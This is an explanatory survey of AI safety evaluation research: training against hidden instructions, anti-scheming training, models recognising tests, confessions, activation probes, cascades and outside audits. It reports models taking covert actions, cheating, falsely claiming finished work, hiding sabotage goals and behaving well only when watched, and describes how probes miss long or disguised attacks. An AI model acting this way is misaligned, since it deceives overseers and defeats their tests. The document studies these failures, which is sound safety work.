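Training models to resist attacks can make them worse at harmless tasks. To help agents resist instructions that attackers hide in what the agents read, developers train models on labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models with this training as agents and found that they failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, before they had read anything that could contain an attack. The same models without the training failed at the first step on 3%.

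Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, report a worse result. An attacker wrote text asking the agent to remove a particular user to demonstrate the account-deletion feature "as part of QA testing". The original model refused, but the model trained to resist attacks carried out such attacks 78% of the time, apparently because it had learned to react to words common in its training attacks, which these requests didn't contain.

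Li and Zhao conclude that safety training can make an agent less safe, and that no training can make an agent's actions safe. They argue that a deletion is harmful if the user didn't authorise it, and that the authorisation is not in the text the model reads. They want software outside the model to check each action against the user's permissions, and they see this as a reason to remove defences from the model.

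The experiments support the claim that one kind of training made some models less safe, but the general conclusion goes too far. A shop can write its refund limit into the agent's standing instructions, but the agent might still mistake an attacker's instruction for the shop's. A limit in the payment software is therefore a better safeguard against large losses. Software that blocks refunds above $500 still can't tell whether a customer deserves a $45 refund, so the model has to judge that.

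Resistance to such attacks can also improve. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on one of Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions, though the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from safety training.

### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to teach two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, general rules instead of warning signs. They wanted to reduce covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The models learned to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbade deception, required the models to report violations, and told them to refuse and alert someone if they could not comply.

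The training covered a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking a rule. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training and included more than 180 test environments. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task and can falsely claim to have finished it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Covert actions, o3** | 13% | 0.4% |
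| **Covert actions, o4-mini** | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| **Deception in conversations typical of real use** | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| **Runs in which o3 mentioned being tested** | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| **Runs in which o4-mini mentioned being tested** | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but deception in ordinary conversations only halved. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently and doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. A deployer should probably give more weight to the second result, because its customers will have ordinary conversations with the model.

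The improvement mostly survived further training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that after more training in skills such as programming, o4-mini's rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model became slightly more inclined to treat the rules as suggestions. In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly pursue the goal of sabotaging its successor. The anti-deception training largely suppressed that goal, but determined testers could still bring it out.

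The table would look the same whether a model had stopped deceiving or had become better at hiding its deception. To tell these apart, the researchers examined the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Covert actions became more common when they deleted o3's remarks about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests.

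o3's explicit recognition that it was being tested can't explain most of the 12.6-percentage-point drop in covert actions. Even if all of the 4.5% of runs that mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action, they would account for only 4.5 points of the drop. Unstated recognition could explain more.

OpenAI's later *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traced this kind of reasoning to a part of o3's training that rewarded only ability. During that period, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training was about alignment. Later safety training had uneven effects. In the impossible programming task, reasoning about grading or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from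 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model changed its reasons or stopped writing them down.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it expects graders to reward, without relying on what the model writes. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy is then less honest than the second, the model is following the graders. The two copies of an early version of o3 differed only slightly, but with a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that graders reward honesty was much more honest. This shows that a model can be honest because it expects honesty to score well. It doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, because both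 versions came from before its safety training.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers in the same way as the discrimination metric for agents' confidence, so guessing would get 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers did better than its predecessors. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models spot tests without being asked, or whether they change their behaviour when they do.

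Some models change their behaviour when told that it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment where it could cheat, and it did in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

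Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The real sessions only approximately matched the test cases.

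When a model behaves differently in tests, researchers often take this as a sign that it is hiding its aims. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that the model may instead be behaving as researchers seem to expect. The models they studied classified between 15% and 55% of the prompts as tests, even when the instructions said that the model was serving real users. A scheming model would not usually be expected to misbehave when it suspects a test, though Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated one might if it distrusted the cues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a complicating finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do.

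A developer therefore can't just subtract a correction from its test results, because the error may go in either direction. OpenAI has faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face breach, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. But Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo Research thought this limited what its own tests of Astra could show. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

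Anthropic has the same difficulty. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The decision was honest, but it left anyone who wanted an independent opinion without one.

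### What a finite test cannot settle

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish an aligned model from every model that behaves well only when tested. Two explanations θ and θ′ of a model's behaviour are indistinguishable under a test if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of results D

that is, if both give every possible result the same probability.

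Take two refund agents. Agent A always refunds what the customer paid. Agent B does the same for customers whose email addresses end in "@example.com", and refunds everyone else double. If all the addresses in the tester's database end that way, both agents pass 10,000 tests out of 10,000. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | pass) / P(A | pass) = [P(pass | B) / P(pass | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

Both agents are certain to pass, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A tester who thought A was 19 times as likely as B before the tests should still think so afterwards, and a million more tests with the same addresses wouldn't help.

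The tester could use more realistic addresses, which would expose agent B. But another agent might respond to the order dates, or to the way testers write. For any finite list of tests, one can describe an agent that behaves well on that list and badly elsewhere. This is true of a model that learned an accidental pattern as well as one that deceives.

Santos-Grueiro also built such a model by training a small version of Llama, Meta's freely available model. It complied perfectly when the prompt plainly signalled an evaluation, and behaved differently when the signal was less explicit. This proves that ordinary training methods can produce a model like agent B, but it doesn't show how often commercial training does so by accident.

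The best reply to the argument is that tests still limit the risk within the range of conditions they cover. An agent that overpaid everyone would fail immediately, and Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests can find specific failures and put bounds on behaviour under the tested conditions. How much a clean record reveals about other conditions depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises each test with probability d and then always behaves well, and otherwise fails with probability f. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

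(1 − (1 − d) × f)^n

and the 3/n rule becomes

f < 3 / (n × (1 − d))

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on f is 0.1% if the model never recognises a test, 1% if it recognises nine tests in ten, and 10% if it recognises 99 in 100. If it recognises every test, there is no limit. The formula also assumes that the model is no better at recognising the tests in which it would misbehave than other tests, which may be too optimistic.

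Making tests harder to recognise can therefore help as much as running many more of them. Developers can base tests on real conversations, but Infobae reports that models may still notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool results. Developers can also train models to rely less on cues that distinguish tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026) did this with several models in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. The training reduced the planted misbehaviour without measurably making the models less useful, but in some experiments the misbehaviour disappeared and then returned as the training became stronger.

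How seriously to take agents like B is still in dispute. An employer can't prove that a new cashier who is honest during a trial week will stay honest either, but most employers find trial weeks informative because they know a lot about cashiers. Nobody has comparable experience with new AI models, and the findings of Højmark and colleagues are a good reason not to dismiss agent B as far-fetched.

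### OpenAI's confessions

If a model's behaviour in tests can mislead developers, they might try asking the model what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to answer truthfully. A confession is a second output that the model gives after its ordinary answer.

1. The model answers a request, and the training software scores the answer in the usual way.
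2. A new message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implied instructions that the answer should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, by checking whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are there. This score never affects the reward for the original answer.

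In one experiment, a user asked for a chef's letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count the words reliably, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, which fooled a weak automated judge. In its confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that learns to fool its tests might not also learn to fool the judge that scores its confessions. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. Training then favours the trick. Lying about the trick might also work 50% of the time, but a truthful confession is easy to verify because it can point to the exact line of code. As long as the judge accepts the truthful confession more than half the time,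 confessing earns a higher reward than lying.

OpenAI tested this by training a model's answers and confessions with the same weak judge. The model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations.

OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show what share of violations the model failed to confess. That share would be a tenth if the model broke its instructions in 44% of cases, and half if it did so in 8.8%.

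Most of the missing confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Confessions therefore work better for cheating than for honest errors, which limits their use for reliability. For example, an agent that misreads $45 as $450 will report that it refunded the right amount because it hasn't detected the error.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name a specific instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test in which a high score would stop the model's release. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid the high score. A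 forum judging the model's conduct would particularly want to know that reason.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) describe a later variant that keeps the confessing part separate. They add a set of weights that is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer, so training the reviewer can't change the answers. They tested it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to follow invented quirks, such as mentioning countries' populations for no reason, and to deny doing so. Without the added weights, the model never admitted anything. With them, the best version flagged 96.6% of the affected replies and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model that read the same replies flagged only 46.1% of the affected ones, so the added weights seem to draw on information inside the model that an outside reader lacks.

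Simply asking a model about itself works much less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of how they would behave in a situation correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and that the models understated their harmful behaviour. Predicting its own behaviour is a different task for a model from reviewing a reply it has just written, but a forum should still be wary of a chatbot's assurance that it would never lie.

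### What a confession is worth to a forum

A model's confession is testimony, and whoever holds the model to account should look for evidence that supports it. Courts take a person's admission seriously partly because people rarely invent facts that will hurt them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that was rewarded in training for confessing. The credibility of its confessions depends only on how accurate its past confessions have been and on whatever other evidence confirms them.

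Rewarding a model's confessions separately from its answers resembles the protection for pilots who report their mistakes to NASA, because both remove a reason to keep quiet. If a developer started lowering an answer's score because of what the model confessed, the model would lose that protection and could learn to confess less.

When the shop's agent confesses that it refunded $450 for one headset, investigators can confirm the refund from the payment log in seconds. If the agent adds that it misread the price, they can use the log to check which price the order system returned, but not to learn why the agent used a different one. A confession is often most useful for helping investigators decide where to look.

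Even an accurate reviewer produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 replies, of which 1% are bad, and a reviewer is as accurate as the one that Dietz and colleagues built. It flags about 97 of the 100 bad replies, but also about 465 good ones. This would still help an engineer, who could check 562 replies instead of 10,000, but a forum that relied on a flag alone would be wrong about five times in six. Only about three bad replies would be among the 9,438 that the reviewer cleared, provided it detects the misconduct in question equally well.

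Santos-Grueiro's argument also applies to confessions, because a model could confess in tests and stay silent in real use. Barak and colleagues have a partial answer. The judge doesn't need to be told in advance whether the model misbehaved, so a developer can train confessions on many kinds of ordinary tasks instead of a few special tests that the model might learn to recognise. That makes confessing more likely to carry over to real use, but doesn't prove that it will. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

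The company that runs the model usually decides when to ask for a confession and who sees it. A shop could ask its agent about the same refund five times and show a court only the mildest confession. To be useful as evidence, a confession should therefore go into a tamper-evident log as soon as the model writes it, along with the exact question and every other confession the shop requested about that refund.

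## Reading a model's internal states

A confession is text that a model has learned to write. Developers can also look at the numbers the model computes as it produces text. Training on confessions doesn't directly shape these numbers.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is often thousands of numbers long. A single activation rarely means much by itself, but similar kinds of text tend to produce similar lists.

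A probe uses that similarity. To build one, researchers label a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. Training software then finds probe weights that give the harmful prompts high scores and the harmless ones low scores, without changing the model itself.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. In the form that Oldfield, Torr and colleagues use in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), the software averages the activations over all the tokens in a prompt and computes

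s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where the z's are the d averaged activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold and flags any prompt whose p is above it.

Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, and a two-token prompt produces (3, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The average is (2, −1, 0.5). If the weights are 1, −0.5 and 2, and b is −2, then s = −2 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. A threshold of 0.7 would flag this prompt, but 0.9 would not. The calculation adds very little compute because the model already computes the activations.

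### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because an attacker's questions can look much like a network defender's, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The training set had 3,175 examples, none very long.

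Some of the test prompts were very long, up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among collections of code. A linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of the long ones. It missed more of the long ones because it averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. If each token of an attack scores 6 and each ordinary token scores −3, a prompt with 20 tokens of each kind averages 1.5, so p is 0.82 as before. If the same 20 attack tokens sit among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is almost exactly −3 and p is about 0.05.

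One solution is to use the highest-scoring token instead of the average, which is roughly how a design called MultiMax works. But a long prompt contains many tokens that might score high by accident, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that moves a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result. The probe learns the weights in training.

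They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, to test about 2,500 designs. The resulting design resembled MultiMax and had about the same error as the selected probe. Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive.

The alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads and classifies each prompt. The table compares two of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role.

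| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short attacks missed** | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| **Long attacks missed** | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| **Attacks built up over several messages, missed** | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| **Attacks disguised in a story, missed** | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless long prompts flagged** | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

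The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Kramár and colleagues call the two comparable in accuracy, which is fair when accuracy is measured by weighted error. (They also write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their main results don't support this.) Because nearly all real prompts are harmless, the weighted error counts flagging a harmless prompt ten times as heavily as missing an attack. A probe can therefore have a weighted error of 2.64% and still miss more than two in five of the disguised attacks.

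Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

### Cascades

A developer can combine a probe, which takes little compute, with a more accurate language model in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, and the software sends only the doubtful cases to the language model. This requires two thresholds. If they were 0.1 and 0.9, a prompt with a p of 0.03 would go through, one with 0.96 would trigger the safeguard, and the toy prompt with 0.82 would go to the language model for a decision.

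The cascade with the lowest error in the Gemini study sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one appendix puts the share at about 3%. If one Flash check costs one unit, checking 100,000 prompts of similar length with Flash alone costs 100,000 units. At the 8% rate, the cascade costs 8,000 units for Flash and at most 10 for the probe, roughly a twelfth as much.

Kramár and colleagues also report a much cheaper setting, which had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. By the same arithmetic, this setting sends about 2% of prompts to Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse, because the probe was more often right than Flash when the probe's score was extreme. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the savings are much better established than the gains in accuracy.

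*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a different task, also found that cascades save money. It trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of the language models they were compared with, and their average AUROC on six outside datasets was above 0.91. AUROC measures how well the probes separate high-stakes from low-stakes conversations, just as the discrimination metric measures how well agents' confidence separates successes from failures.

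The best probe, though, detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%, at a threshold that gave false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Their cascade could match one of the language models while sending it only 40% of conversations, but it never beat the strongest one.

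A cascade can also consist of one probe. Oldfield and colleagues start with a linear formula and add terms for products of two activations, then three, and so on. The software stops early if the first terms give a clear answer. They suggest that a regulator could ask for more terms where it wants a stronger check. The number of terms would be simple to specify, but the regulator would still need evidence that the extra terms catch more of the cases it cares about.

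### From a good score to a useful alarm

A probe with a high AUROC can still be poor at raising alarms. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmless cases score 0.1 and the other ten score 0.95, while every harmful case scores 0.9. The AUROC is 0.90. But to keep false alarms below 5%, the operator has to set the threshold at 0.95 or higher, so the probe misses every harmful case.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instruction contained in material it has read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Other probes in the same test produced false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

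Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one case. Gao ran each case ten times. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run, and the runs are independent, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten runs (1 − 0.95^10). A developer could truthfully report the 5% rate per run even though the staff who review the alarms would have to deal with the 40% rate per case.

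Setting a threshold also takes enough harmless examples. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 60 independent examples (59, to be exact) to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. One of Gao's four tests had only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold. A less careful report could have claimed zero false alarms for that test, which would have been misleading because an alarm without a threshold never goes off.

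As Adams did for reliability figures, Gao wants any report on a monitor to state certain details, including what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, what counts as one alarm, how the tester set the threshold, and which alternative the tester compared it with. None of the four tests met Gao's full standard for an alarm. The tests were small, and the two that Gao planned from the start used one 7-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show that probes generally fail. In two of the tests, adding a probe to a text-based check caught noticeably more cases at the 5% setting.

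### A probe detects correlates

A p of 0.82 means that the activations resemble those of the prompts labelled harmful in training. The resemblance may come from something other than harm that those prompts had in common. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes classified a message as high-stakes when its writer described going through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer classified the message as high-stakes. The probe also misclassified prompts that used ethical language for unethical ends, such as advocating "responsible money laundering".

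*False Sense of Security* (2025) found the same weakness in probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and trigger words, and did poorly when the researchers controlled for these patterns. A standard test can easily miss this weakness if its malicious prompts have the same style as those in the training set.

Because a probe reads the inside of a model, it is tempting to think it reveals intentions that no outside reader could discover. Gao has a short argument against this. A model computes its activations from its input, so someone who had the whole input and unlimited skill could predict the model's behaviour at least as well without them. In symbols,

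I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is the behaviour, A the activations and O everything the model has received. Once O is known, A adds no information about Y.

Real readers have limited skill, so this argument is no reason to give up on probes. Dietz and colleagues' self-reviewing model, for example, did much better than an outside reader of the same replies. But the argument does mean that a probe's advantage is that it takes fewer resources and is more convenient, and a tester has to show that advantage by comparing the probe with a good text-based check.

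### Getting the same verdict twice

If someone disputes a probe's result and runs the probe again, the second result may be different. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A company that serves a model usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions.

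Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how rounding affects a probe's verdicts on three small models by varying the group size and the arithmetic precision. When the probe read the end of the user's prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs. Rounding has a much larger effect once the model starts writing, because a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that may change too. When the probe read the twentieth token of the reply, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different text, but only 0.15% where the text had matched.

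Overall accuracy barely moved, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, while accuracy shifted by an average of 0.31 percentage points. An engineer who watches only accuracy could reasonably ignore these changes, but they matter to a person whose account the company suspended because of one verdict.

To fix this, the company should save the text the model produced and rerun the probe on it, instead of generating a new reply. It can also use more precise arithmetic for audits. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the group size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. However, Khatri tested the probes on easy tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary messages. Harder safety tasks have more borderline cases, so their verdicts would probably change more often.

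Updates to the model are a bigger threat to probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision rarely did much harm. After further training, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for prompts that a model should refuse were the most robust. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes performed worse after refusal training, while compression alone caused no comparable drop.

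The information usually remains after such training, but in a slightly different form. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes in all 111 cases that needed it by realigning the activations, without any newly labelled examples. A developer can therefore keep its probes working with little effort, but only if it checks them after each update.

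### Interpretability as evidence for outside oversight

Probes belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that interpretability should supply evidence for auditors, certification bodies, insurers and corporate buyers. They want developers to design models so that outsiders can trace a decision to the parts of the model that produced it, and to keep these traces permanently. An auditor could then check whether a lending model's decision depended on an applicant's race, instead of inferring this from the model's answers.

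Sengupta and colleagues look beyond probes because a probe can't show that a pattern causes a behaviour. To test for causes, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. This gives much stronger evidence than a probe's score, but Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow, requires experts and doesn't yet scale to the largest models. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour, and Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive story about a model's workings gives an auditor false confidence.

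An experiment on audit reports suggests that the warning is justified. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports, the model could draw on notes and quotations from the passage, and for others, on the output of interpretability tools applied to a second model as it read the passage. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

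| | Notes on the passage | Internal evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| **Claims tied to the passage** | 4.52 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| **Usefulness** | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| **Misuse of evidence (lower is better)** | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

Reports with only internal evidence cited more than twice as many items as those with only the notes, but tied their claims to the passage less well. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong passage, the model cited it almost as often, with 9.65 citations per report instead of 10.13. Of these 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the passage but badly misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

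A human expert might well have noticed the mismatch. The task also favours the notes, since the answer was in the passage, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden aim has no such text. Even so, a forum should ask whether a report's conclusion would have changed if its internal findings had come from a different case, rather than be impressed by how many there are. Yoo's swap is an easy way to test this.

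Outsiders need access to a model's activations before they can do any of this. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives only its text. McKenzie and colleagues, Gao, Khatri and Duan could do their work because they chose models that anyone can download, while Google's staff developed the probes for Gemini. For a closed model, outsiders need permission from the developer, which can also decide which layers, prompts and versions they see. Without access, a forum has only the developer's account of its own probe. Laws could require access, and experiments with different kinds of access show how much auditors gain from it.

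### One probe, two uses

Suppose an attacker breaks into a hospital's network with a chatbot's help. The developer's probe had scored the attacker's request at 0.62, below the threshold of 0.7, so the chatbot answered. The engineers can use that score immediately. They can add the request to the training set, try a lower threshold on last month's prompts and count the extra false alarms. They don't have to find out exactly why this request scored 0.62, as long as the next version does better overall.

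The hospital sues, and a court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The probe's score matters because it shows what the developer could have noticed. The court can judge whether the request was harmful by reading it. To confirm that the score really was 0.62 at the time, the developer needs to have logged it along with the request, the model version, the probe's weights and the threshold. Many companies would be tempted to log only the prompts they flagged, which would leave no record of this request because it was not flagged.

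An independent expert should be able to run the same probe on the saved request and get the same result. The court also needs the probe's error rates on similar requests, measured with a threshold chosen before the test. If the developer knew that the probe missed a quarter of such attacks, it should have to explain what other protection it had.

The court may also ask why the threshold was 0.7. Engineers can calculate the consequences of a threshold, but somebody has to decide how many missed attacks to accept to avoid wrongly flagging one customer. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 70% of the attacks disguised in stories instead of 42%. Either choice might be defensible, but in Bovens's terms the developer is accountable for it only if a forum can require the developer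 to justify it.

Using a probe as evidence can conflict with using it as a safeguard, which may depend on keeping it secret. Someone who has the probe and the model's weights can search for harmful prompts that score low, so publishing the probe could ruin it as a safeguard. The developer can instead put a fingerprint of the probe and its threshold in a tamper-evident log on the day it starts using them, and give an outsider a copy of the fingerprint. In a dispute, the developer can show the probe and threshold in confidence to the court's expert, who can check that they match the fingerprint.

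## What outside auditors can find with different kinds of access

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors of a closed model often see only its replies to their messages, and deeper access is rare. To test how much access matters, researchers have hidden flaws in models and asked auditors with different kinds of access to find them.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

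| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Send requests as any customer could | The product fails in the ways the auditor found | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter |
| Model without safeguards | Send the same requests with filters off, or to a version without refusal training | What the model can do, and how much the safeguards block | Abilities that the auditor's prompts didn't bring out |
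| Internals | Read and alter activations, compute harmful inputs, train the model further | Weaknesses and dormant abilities that ordinary requests miss | What the internal patterns mean |
| Training data | Search for harmful, biased or planted examples | Where a behaviour probably came from | Whether the model learned what the data contain |
| Company documents and staff | Read internal test results and design decisions, and ask about them | What the company knew, and whether its public claims match its own results | How the model behaves in cases nobody recorded |

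An auditor who asks a public chatbot for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to help, has learned to refuse, or was blocked by a filter. The auditor can find out by turning off the filters and asking a version of the model without refusal training. If that version writes a working attack, the public's safety depends on the refusal training and filters.

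The usual labels for access are too vague to show what an auditor could do. Besides black-box and white-box access, researchers use "grey-box" for access to some internals and "outside-the-box" for access to documents, data and code. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to a model without refusal training as black-box and further training on the auditor's own data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies both as outside-the-box. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could do.

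It should also give how much time evaluators had. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

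### The argument against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access, mainly because a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Like Santos-Grueiro, they conclude that a finite number of good replies can't rule out failures.

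Access to internals makes the search for failures more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to alter an image slightly so that a classifier's score f for the wrong answer rises as fast as possible. With queries alone, the auditor can change one pixel at a time by a small amount ε and estimate its effect as

(f(image with pixel i changed by ε) − f(image)) / ε

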